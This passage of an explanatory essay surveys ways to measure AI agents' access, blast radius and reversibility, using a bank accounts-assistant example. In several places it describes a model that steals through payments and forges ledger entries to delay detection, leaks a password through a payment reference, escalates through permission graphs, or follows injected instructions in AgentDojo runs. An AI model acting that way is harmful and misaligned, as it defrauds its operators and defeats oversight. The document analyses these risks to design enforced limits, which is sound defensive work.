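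Newer work has the same ambiguity. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects ways to measure how agentic a system is. One of its five dimensions, "environmental interaction", includes an agent's impact on its environment, but the measures for it mostly concern skill, such as how well an agent navigates or copes with faults. One is an index that adds a point when an agent makes the best use of a tool and subtracts a point for misuse. An assessor could run all of these tests without learning whether the tool writes to a test ledger or a live one.

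### Scoring impact from an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) divide autonomy into impact and human oversight. They score both by reading an agent's code, which is cheaper and safer than running the agent to see what it does.

Impact has two parts, actions and environment, each with three levels. For actions, an agent at the lowest level can only converse, one at the middle level has tools for specific purposes, and one at the highest can run any code. For the environment, the lowest level limits internet access, memory and computing power. At the middle level, the agent runs in a container, a software enclosure that stops it from directly altering the host computer. At the highest, it can reach both the internet and the host. Oversight covers how the developer has arranged the agents' interactions, how often they consult a human, and whether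 anyone can see what they are doing.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, by looking for particular settings in their code. For example, an application got the highest level for actions unless its code turned off code execution. Eight of the ten reached that level, and seven reached the highest level for the environment. Seven had agents that never consulted a user.

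The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.60 for the environment but only 0.30 for actions, the lowest of the five attributes. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do. Kappa may overstate the disagreement, because it tends to fall when most cases belong to one category, as they did here. Even so, trained raters with a written guide and only three levels disagreed about what agents could do. Ratings on the efficacy matrix, which depend on looser judgements, could easily vary as much.

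Code inspection also measures an agent's technical reach but not the importance of its work. An agent that can run any code on a spare laptop gets the highest levels for both actions and environment. The accounts assistant in setting C gets only the middle level for actions because it has three tools for specific purposes. Setting B gets the same level. Cihon and colleagues recognise that using an agent for critical work increases its impact, but the code of a general framework does not show what people will use it for.

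An assessor can read an application's code to see whether its developer kept a safe default. AutoGen runs code in a container by default, and most of the applications kept the framework's default settings. One of them, Composio, consistently overrode the default so that code ran outside the container. An assessor could find this in minutes, but would still have to test the running system to confirm that a container blocks a connection.

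### Rating autonomy alone

Some scales deliberately leave out impact. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and sets five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At level 4 the user only approves certain actions, and at level 5 the user only watches.

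Their reason is that developers can choose the level of autonomy without changing the agent's capability or its environment. They illustrate this by describing how an agent would work at different levels with the same model, tools, computer and user request. When asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI, the level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. The level 3 agent plans the research itself and checks its sources with the user.

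Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency. Agency, as they use the term, depends partly on the tools an agent has, so it is close to access. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They think agency and autonomy can be adjusted separately to govern agents, but their scale rates only autonomy.

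This avoids the double counting in the efficacy matrix, since a human approval step affects only one score. But autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk, since the calculator agent and the payment agent in setting C could both be at level 5. The level also doesn't show what enforces the user's role. The payment agent would be at level 4 whether the bank's software holds each payment for a bookkeeper's approval or the agent is merely told to ask first, although only the software limits its access.

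Two frameworks also treat autonomy as a separate factor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents into risk tiers, rates autonomy on Feng and colleagues' levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has its own scale, from A0 for observing to A4 for acting and delegating authority to other agents, and sets permissions separately. For example, a limit on payment value can apply even at A1, where the agent can only propose payments. An assessor would rate setting C as A3, which allows independent action within set bounds, and list the bank's limits alongside that rating.

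*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the environment better. One of its three dimensions is delegated authority, which runs from making recommendations to changing things directly. Another is environmental coupling, which runs from synthetic or resettable states, through "bounded live services", to shared social and physical environments where effects are hard to reverse. A bank's payment service fits the middle of this scale, and raters don't have to decide whether money is physical to place it there.

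Applied to the accounts assistant as designed, without the hidden route to the live ledger, the scales give these results:

| Scale | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.1 | E.2 to E.4 |
| Directness of impact | Low | High | High |
| Actions, scored from code | Conversation only | Specific tools | Specific tools |
| User's role | Operator | Observer | Observer |
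| Coupling to what the agent changes | Resettable draft | Resettable test ledger | Live ledger and payment service |

Only efficacy and environmental coupling distinguish setting B from setting C, because both depend on what the agent's actions affect. An assessor could keep the two scores separate by using coupling to describe the environment and an autonomy scale to describe supervision. None of the five would necessarily change if the bank raised its limit from $10,000 to $10 million per payment.

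## Measuring how many outcomes an agent can cause and how far damage can spread

To know how much money it could lose through an agent, a company needs a measure that rises when the bank raises the payment limit. An assessor can count the different outcomes the agent can cause, which shows how broad its access is. The assessor can also work out the agent's blast radius, which is everything that could be damaged if the agent fails or is misused.

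### Counting outcomes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested quantifying an agent's control by its "empowerment". Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), defined this as the most information that an agent's later observations can contain about the actions it took. They wanted a single quantity, not a measure of risk, that could explain why a bacterium benefits from being near sugar, a chimpanzee from having high status and a person from having money in the bank. Their answer was that each of these advantages gives the agent more options.

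In symbols, with A for the agent's action and S for what it observes afterwards:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before anyone knows the action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

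The formula simplifies in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. H(S) is largest when every possible outcome is equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show, in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, that this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart.

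Suppose the accounts assistant can file an invoice in any of eight folders and can see afterwards where it went. Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If two of the eight commands lead to the same folder, there are only seven possible outcomes and empowerment falls to about 2.8 bits. If the filing software ignores the command and picks one of the eight folders at random, all eight outcomes are still possible, but the assistant's empowerment is zero because its command doesn't affect where the invoice goes.

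The figure also depends on how many actions the assessor counts. Filing two invoices gives 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. In a maze that Salge and colleagues use as an example, an agent can move in four directions or stay still. Two turns allow 25 sequences of moves, but in open space these end in only 13 squares, or 3.7 bits. An assessor comparing agents has to use the same period for all of them.

Empowerment has one advantage over the efficacy scale as a measure of access, which is that its formula already assumes a fully competent model. An assessor using the efficacy matrix has to add that assumption. Salge and colleagues explain that the empowerment calculation treats the agent as free to choose any action, whatever it would do in practice. A model that misfiles every invoice therefore has the same 3 bits as one that files them all correctly, provided both have the same folders and see the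 same results.

### Why more outcomes need not mean more risk

Suppose one agent can set a document in any of 1,000 fonts, and another has a single button that deletes all the company's customer records. The font agent has an empowerment of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The other agent can press the button or leave it alone, so it has two outcomes and an empowerment of 1 bit. The font agent scores far higher because empowerment counts outcomes without regard to their importance.

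*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) identifies a general version of this problem. It studies AI assistants meant to increase a person's power, so it concerns the person's options, not the danger from an agent. It compares empowerment with a measure based on how likely the person would be to attain each goal on a list if the person pursued it. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to the goals, even when another interface would let the person attain every goal.

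Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent able to attain many goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that high empowerment does not guarantee it can attain any of them. An assessor could adapt this by replacing the goals with a list of harms and asking whether the agent can cause each one. The delete button would then count and the fonts would not. Someone would have to write the list and judge which outcomes matter, which measuring empowerment does not require.

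Empowerment also leaves out effects that the agent never observes. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism. Their earlier paper points out that a neurosurgeon may see you making a particular neuron fire, but you will never know that you control it if you never perceive the result. Leaving out unobserved effects makes sense in a theory of how animals behave, but it is a serious omission when rating an agent. If the bank in setting C sent its confirmations only to the bookkeeper, payments could add nothing to the assistant's empowerment, even though the money would still leave the account.

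An assessor can correct this by counting changes to the bank account instead of changes the agent can see, but the count may still be a poor guide to the possible loss. If the bank accepts any whole-dollar payment from $1 to $10,000, a single payment has 10,000 possible amounts, or about 13.3 bits. If it accepts any amount from one cent to $100, the count is the same, but the largest possible loss is a hundred times smaller.

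### Reach in a permission graph

Damage can also spread beyond the systems on an agent's tool list, because control of one system often brings access to another. Engineers can draw these connections as a permission graph. Each node is an asset, such as a server or a password, and an arrow from one asset to another means controlling the first gives access to the second. Some researchers define the scope of an action's impact as all the resources an actor can reach in such a graph, according to *SoK*, a review of research on trust and authorisation in AI agents (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025).

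For example, a coding agent might have a login to a build server, the machine that assembles a company's software. The server stores a key to the customer database, and the database contains a working login for the company's mailing service:

build server → customer database → mailing service

To find the agent's reach, the assessor starts with the assets it already controls, adds every asset that an arrow leads to from them, and repeats until nothing new appears. The agent's inventory has one entry, but its reach covers three systems. If the database key were removed from the build server, the agent could no longer reach the other two.

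This calculation assumes that the agent finds and uses every arrow, so it may overstate the reachable set for a weaker model. It can also understate the reachable set, because it includes only the arrows that somebody has drawn. Anthropic's staff, for example, would have drawn no arrow from their test environments to the public internet. People are especially hard to include, because whether to draw an arrow through an administrator depends on how persuasive the model is.

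Counting the assets an agent can reach has the same weakness as counting outcomes, because a thousand test files would outweigh one payroll system. Naming the critical assets the agent can reach is more informative.

### Permissions that are harmless apart and harmful together

An agent that can both read private mail and send information outside the company can leak everything in the mailbox to an outsider. An agent with only one of these permissions cannot leak any of it.

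An ordinary permission graph cannot represent an outcome that requires two permissions together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof, which also applies to the mail example. The graph has three nodes: "read private mail", "send mail outside" and "leak private mail". Neither permission is enough for a leak, so the graph must have no path to the leak from either one. But then it also shows no path to the leak for an agent that starts with both permissions. If the assessor adds an arrow from "read private mail" to "leak private mail", the graph will wrongly show that every agent able to read mail can leak it.

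The difficulty arises because reach in an ordinary graph simply adds up. For any two sets of permissions P and Q:

reach(P and Q together) = reach(P) combined with reach(Q)

If a forbidden outcome is missing from both sets on the right, it cannot appear on the left. Spera solves this with a directed hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several nodes and applies only when the agent has all of them. The mail example needs one such arrow:

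{read private mail, send mail outside} → leak private mail

The same proof applies to two agents with one permission each if they can combine those permissions. A company could approve a mail-reading agent and a mail-sending agent separately, then create the leak by letting them exchange messages.

Spera's result depends on three assumptions. The first is that an agent keeps every capability it gains, which would be false for a password that expires or an approval that covers a single payment. Spera's "capabilities" include tools and software services as well as models. The second is that someone supplies the list of forbidden outcomes and the rules about what leads to what, such as the rule about reading and sending mail, since the mathematics is used only to derive the consequences of those rules. The third is that every node stands for a real capability. Spera acknowledges that an ordinary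 graph can represent the combination if someone adds an artificial node for having both permissions, and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

The theorem's main lesson is therefore that approving permissions one at a time is not enough, however carefully the assessor examines each one, and neither is a graph with only simple arrows.

Setting B already contains a combination of this kind. The assistant needs both the emailed password and the tool that accepts other ledgers' addresses to change the live ledger:

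{mailbox} → ledger password

{ledger password, ledger tool} → live ledger

The assessor starts with the mailbox and the ledger tool, then adds the password, and then the live ledger. Access to the live ledger requires both the password and the tool, so an arrow from the password alone would wrongly show that an agent that can only read mail can reach it. The company can block this route by either changing the password or restricting the tool to the test ledger's address.

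Agents' tasks often include a step that needs several earlier results at once, such as working out the cheapest trip from flight and hotel prices. Spera found such steps in 42.6% of 900 recorded or planned tasks from two public benchmarks. An automated rule identified many of these cases, and Spera had not yet finished checking the result on two further benchmarks. The figure covers ordinary requirements, so it does not measure how often permissions combine to cause harm.

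Dangerous combinations can also be hard to recognise. Setting C has no tool for sending mail, but a bank payment often carries a short reference that the recipient can read. The assistant could put a password from the mailbox in that field and pay an outsider one cent. The rule about reading and sending mail does not seem to apply here, so a better rule would cover any channel that carries text out of the company.

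### The maximum loss from payments

For payments, an assessor can express the blast radius in money. An agent's maximum loss is the most harm it could do within its granted access before someone stops it. Suppose that in setting C, with the bank's existing limits, the company would take two days to notice a problem and block further payments. Then:

maximum loss = payment limit × payments per day × days until detection

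= $10,000 × 50 × 2

= $1,000,000

If the bank raised its limit to $10 million per payment, the maximum loss would rise to $1 billion, or to the money available in the account if that were less.

The calculation does not depend on the model, because the bank enforces the limits. A more capable model might choose more convincing recipients or better moments to pay, but the bank would still reject a payment of $10,001 or a 51st payment in one day. The same bound applies whether the loss comes from a misplaced decimal point, a fraudster's email or deliberate theft by the model. Limits written only in the assistant's instructions would not guarantee this bound.

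Outside enforcement gives this protection only if the assistant cannot change the limits or get around them. The assessor should check whether the assistant could use its present access to reach the bank's settings, a second account or an employee who can raise the limit. The maximum also depends on the limit's exact wording. If the bank resets the count at midnight, a 48-hour period that begins late one evening can include payments from three calendar days, so the assistant could make 150 payments, for a maximum of $1.5 million.

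The time until detection is the weakest part of the bound, because it may depend on the model. In setting C the assistant also writes to the live ledger, so it could record false invoices to match its payments, and a bookkeeper who compared the ledger with the bank statement would find that they agree. A more capable model might do this well enough to delay detection from two days to two months, at a loss of $500,000 a day.

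With a total spending cap, the maximum loss no longer depends on time. If the bank stopped all payments after $200,000 until a person renewed the allowance, no more than $200,000 could leave the account between renewals. That person would need to check the payments against something the assistant cannot alter, such as the suppliers' own records.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend placing several such limits around an agent, one inside another: a sandbox around the program, restrictions on files and networks, and limits on the rate of requests and on spending. They argue that approving each action is not enough, because some actions are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Fifty payments of $10,000 would fit that description if each looked like an ordinary bill. Their description of the method includes no measurements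 of losses, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how the limits work.

The $1,000,000 covers only money that leaves through the payment tool. The assistant in setting C has other ways to do harm:

| Route to harm | Limit enforced outside the agent | Most it could do in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $10,000 each, 50 a day | Send out $1,000,000 |
| Live ledger | New entries only | Add any number of false entries, of any size |
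| Mailbox | Reading only | Expose every message, if it finds a way to send text out |

False ledger entries could lead managers to make bad decisions or file a wrong tax return, and the bank's limits would not prevent either. Because the bank caps how much money can leave the account each day, detecting a problem sooner reduces the loss, but a password leaked from the mailbox can do most of its damage within minutes.

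The assessor should therefore write "$1,000,000 through payments" and list the other routes beside it, even those no one can quantify. The bound also doesn't subtract any payments the company recovers, and turning it into an expected loss would require an estimate of how likely the harm is.

### Scores for scope

Most actions do not come with a price, and researchers have proposed more general ways to describe how widely their effects could spread. Shi and colleagues give each action a risk score from three factors. One is the confidentiality of the data, another is how hard the action is to reverse, and the third is scope, which they also call blast radius. An action confined to one user's session has low scope, while one that could affect shared systems or critical infrastructure has high scope. The overall risk is the highest of the three scores:

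risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Taking the maximum rather than an average prevents low scores from hiding a high one. A payment in setting C might affect only one supplier, but it would still get a high risk score if the money were hard to recover. However, only the highest of the three factors affects the score. The formula also applies to each action separately, so fifty identical payments each get the same score as a single payment would, and the total loss is not counted.

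Shi and colleagues compare this risk with a score for how far the system can trust the agent's information and plan. The system allows an action if trust divided by risk is above a threshold. They apply the method to a December 2025 incident in which an agent built into a phone, the Doubao AI Phone, reportedly caused services including WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. The agent had been tapping the screen faster than any human could to buy tickets, and the services took it for a bot.

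For that incident, Shi and colleagues set trust at 0.18 and risk at 0.9. The resulting ratio of 0.2 is far below their threshold of 1.2, so their system would have blocked the taps. However, trust was so low that any risk score above 0.15 would have had the same result. The case therefore barely tests the risk score, and it does not test scope at all because they give scope no separate value. They chose these numbers themselves rather than deriving them from the number of frozen accounts or the cost to users.

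*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) splits scope into two parts. "Scale" is the number of people or things an action directly touches, such as one recipient or all employees. "System dependency" is how much other people or systems rely on the thing affected. Editing a company-wide email template has low scale, since it changes one file, but high dependency. An assessor can apply this distinction to a permission graph by recording both what the agent can change directly and what relies on those things.

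In AURA-Eval, Shang and colleagues use scale to test whether models adjust their behaviour when an action affects more people or things, but they do not give an agent a scope score. They started with 157 records of agents using tools, rewrote them to change one source of risk at a time, and asked 20 models for the next action. When the rewrite changed the scale and carrying out the request would itself cause harm, the models acted unsafely in 57% of cases on average. In 14 of 78 cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, it acted unsafely after the change. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the model to be more careful when more is at stake, which is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

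Three language models judged which actions were unsafe. To check this approach, Shang and colleagues compared a larger panel of five models with human annotators. The panel and the annotators agreed on whether an action was safe in 66 of 84 cases. This comparison tests whether the models' judgments match people's, but it doesn't measure how much damage an action would do.

Neither paper's evidence shows that actions with a wider scope lead to larger losses in practice. Checking this would require scoring many agents before anything went wrong and comparing the scores with the losses from their later failures. The maximum-loss figure is easier to test because, unlike a scope score of 0.9, it rules out losses above a certain size. If the company in setting C lost $1.2 million through the payment tool in two days, the assessor would know that a limit had failed or that the calculation had left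 something out.

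## Measuring whether an agent's actions can be undone

The maximum loss in setting C counts every dollar that leaves the account, including money the company later gets back. How much it can get back depends on reversibility, which covers whether anyone can undo an action's effects, who has to do it and what it costs. Researchers have defined reversibility mathematically for agents in small simulated worlds. For agents that use real software, the published scales rely on people's judgement of each tool or type of action.

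### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to train agents to avoid needless damage without listing every kind of damage in advance. For example, an agent that crosses a room should not break a vase in its path, even if nobody mentioned vases. The method penalises the agent for making states of the world unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable.

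An older method asks only whether the agent can still return to a chosen baseline state. Any irreversible act then gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead checks every possible state:

penalty = (1 / |S|) × the sum, over every state x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 otherwise. Because negative differences count as 0, the agent is penalized for the options it destroys and gets no credit for new ones.

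Suppose an agent looks after two records that nobody has backed up. Each record is either present or deleted, so there are four states, and all four remain reachable if the agent does nothing.

| What the agent does | States still reachable | Penalty under the older method | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes one record | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deletes both records | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

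With 100 records, deleting one would make half of the possible states unreachable, giving a penalty of 0.5. Deleting all 100 would raise the penalty only to just under 1. Relative reachability therefore gives larger losses higher penalties, but not in proportion to their size.

Another version of the formula also accounts for the effort of undoing something by multiplying R by a factor such as 0.99 for every step the agent needs. If the company had a backup and restoring a record took one step, deleting that record would have a penalty of about 0.005 instead of about 0.5.

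Relative reachability improves on measuring lost empowerment. An agent that destroys one option and creates another may have as much empowerment as before, but relative reachability still counts the destroyed option as a loss.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, agents in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it was irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

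An assessor also has to choose a baseline, such as what would have happened without the agent. If the accounts assistant pays a genuine $900 invoice that the bookkeeper would have paid the same day, the payment is irreversible, but the outcome is almost the same as it would have been without the assistant.

The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is feasible only in small grid worlds like those in the experiments. It also gives every state equal weight, although people care about some far more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights learned from human feedback. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generalised the method as attainable utility preservation, which penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. It penalises improvements as well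 as losses, because an agent can become better able to pursue those goals by avoiding a shutdown.

### Five classes of recovery

No company can list every possible state of its software, so practical scales sort actions into a few classes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses three: reversible actions, such as clearing a draft; "compensatable" actions, such as sending a mistaken notification that a second message can correct; and irreversible actions, such as completing a financial settlement.

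Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
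| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or effort without a known limit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 requires three things. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for undoing the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a saved copy can meet all three. An audit log may meet only the first, because it shows what changed but doesn't give anyone the power to change it back.

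A tool gets the class of its worst effect unless an explicit rule gives a particular use a lower class. An unrecognised tool gets R4. No rule can lower the class of a tool meant to send information to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later.

Under the second condition, limiting an agent's access can make its mistakes harder to undo. For example, an agent that can only add ledger entries cannot erase the bookkeeper's work or remove its own mistakes. Letting it delete entries would make its errors easier to undo but would also allow it to do more damage.

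### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and used AI to help draft a class for each, from R0 to R4. They rated 62.1% of the tools R0, 21.5% R4, and 16.4% in the three classes between. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are R4. These percentages don't measure how often agents use the tools.

MCP lets a developer label whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy things, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with an open environment such as the web. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), these labels are only hints, and software should not trust them unless it trusts the server they come from, so an assessor may still need to check what the tool does. If a developer leaves the labels blank, the defaults describe a tool that can make destructive changes in an open environment.

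Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into classes for the 481 tools whose labels they could verify. For example, a read-only label became R0, and a label for changes in an open environment became R4. The resulting class differed from the one in the registry for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. Ten tools rated R4 in the registry had read-only labels. The 118 tools included all 13 rated R2, because no combination of labels can express that an action is compensable.

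The registry may be wrong in some of these cases. To check it, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, approving AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi say the review does not measure independent agreement, because Sufi was the only reviewer, is an author and had seen the AI's suggestions. They also found errors in some of the suggestions, so the reviewed ratings are not a reliable standard for judging the registry.

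The mismatches were mostly in the middle of the scale:

| Class in the registry | Tools rated in the review | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review covered every R1 and R2 tool but only some of the others, so the match rate for the whole registry would probably be above half. Still, the review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class, which is worrying because R1 is the highest class at which an agent may change something without asking. An assessor can use the registry to find tools that are clearly harmless or clearly irreversible, but should not let an agent use a tool without asking just because the registry lists it as R1.

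### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule based on the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see how often the rule would interrupt an agent. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data agents read, and from a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 1,209 of the runs, nobody attacked the agent.

The rule required approval at R2 and above. To guard against leaks, it also treated every tool that could send data to an unapproved destination as R4 once the agent had read any data. Waghmare and Sufi could link the attacker's success to a particular action in 29 attacked runs, and they counted how many of those actions each rule would have stopped for approval.

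| When the agent must ask | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| At R2 and above, with the leak guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The 11 additional actions all depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the five classes performed almost exactly like a rule of asking before any change. In these runs, the benefit came from recognising that a tool that seems only to read can also leak data, and grading the changes more finely had almost no effect.

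Because nobody received these requests, the replay shows where the rules would have interrupted the agent but not how much harm they would have prevented. People might have approved the attacks, and agents might have acted differently after a refusal.

### Saving the earlier state

A company can make some actions easier to undo by saving the earlier state first. Waghmare and Sufi let a file edit count as class R1 if the company specifies what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy, and confirms the save before the agent acts. If the save fails, the edit returns to its original class. Saving a file cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

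They tested recovery on four small text files. In some trials, a colleague edited the file after the agent did, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
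| Edited a different paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

All four files gave the same results. Restoring the whole file returned it to its original state, but the company would have lost legitimate work. An assessor who checks only for the original state would record this as a success.

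Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table restored the database's original state but also deleted that row. A safer method saved the old value of a row the agent changed and restored it only if nobody had changed that row since. This also preserved later changes to other rows.

Some standard undo commands also reversed actions only partly. In Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge had been in progress. The registry rated the commit tool R1, and its entry did not include this exception.

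Whether an action could be undone could depend on the user's browser. After the agent closed a tab containing an unsaved plain-text form, reopening the tab recovered the text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a richer editor. An assessor can therefore infer very little about reversibility from the name "close tab".

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results do not show how often recovery fails in general. Later edits always finished before recovery began, so the cases did not test what happens when the two overlap. The cases still show that an action is not safe to delegate just because it has an undo command.

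Other researchers are building recovery into the software that runs agents. *POLAR* (2026) plans recovery steps before a tool runs, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state is easy, because software can delete the latest part of its context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this from restoring the outside world, which depends on what the agent did there. If the company in setting C restored only the assistant to a point before it paid an invoice, the assistant would have no record of the payment and might pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a tool, ACRFence, that guards against this error by recording irreversible effects and restricting what an agent can retry.

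### Twelve classes of action

Banks may find it easier to start from types of business action than from individual tools. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose twelve classes:

| Class | Action | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Full |
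| A4 | Recommend or route | Full |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as closing a case | Partial |
| A7 | Communicate outside | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Transact within bounds, such as a trade with a cancellation window | Partial |
| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
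| A12 | Delegate to or create other agents | Increases other risks |

Each agent gets a list of permitted classes of action and a list of prohibited ones. For example, an agent that investigates failed payments might be allowed to read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but not to move funds or contact customers.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that, judged by these classes alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Ranking them by autonomy alone would reverse the order. Their conclusion fits automation research they cite, in which people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and approve its actions by reflex.

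But the comparison depends on how an assessor classes the assistant. Drafting is A3, which Hsu and colleagues call fully reversible, so the assistant ranks only slightly above the reading agent. It ranks far above only if the click is so automatic that the assistant is in effect moving funds, which is A9. The comparison also excludes data leaks and theft, which Hsu and colleagues put outside their framework. They say access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier, and they record that separately. In setting B, an agent that could only read the mailbox would be at A1 even though the mailbox contains the password to the live ledger.

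None of the classes mentions deletion. Deleting a customer record seems to count as a write to internal records, which is classed as "reversible", but if there is no backup, it would be R4 under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested whether different reviewers would put the same action in the same class, and list this as a question for future research.

### When undoing comes too late

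A reversible action can do great harm before anyone reverses it. One test scenario from Shang and colleagues involves shutting down a computer that runs an intensive-care monitor. Someone can turn the computer back on in a minute, but the patient may already have been harmed. Shang and colleagues therefore treat reversibility, the severity of harm and the number of people affected as separate sources of risk.

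The order of actions matters too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible step early in a task can limit every later correction. If the accounts assistant pays the wrong supplier in its first step, correcting the ledger afterwards makes the books accurate but doesn't recover the money.

Disclosure is even harder to undo, because deleting a message does not remove it from the memory or files of anyone who has read it. Changing a leaked password can stop further use of it, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked salary list.

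### Classing the actions in setting C

The two scales give these results for the accounts assistant:

| Action | Recovery class | Business class | Reason for the recovery class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | R0 | A1 | Changes nothing |
| Add a wrong entry to the live ledger | R2 | A5 | A second entry can cancel it, though both stay on record |
| Pay an established supplier too much | R3 | A9 | The supplier or the bank has to return the money |
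| Pay an unknown account | R4 | A9 | The recipient may refuse or disappear |
| Put a password in a payment reference | R4 | A7 and A9 | An outsider has received it |

The ledger entry is R2 only while it stays inside the company. If the company files a tax return based on it, correcting the ledger no longer undoes all the entry's effects. A cancelling entry is usually a better correction than restoring a saved copy of the ledger, which would erase everything the bookkeeper had entered since the copy was made.

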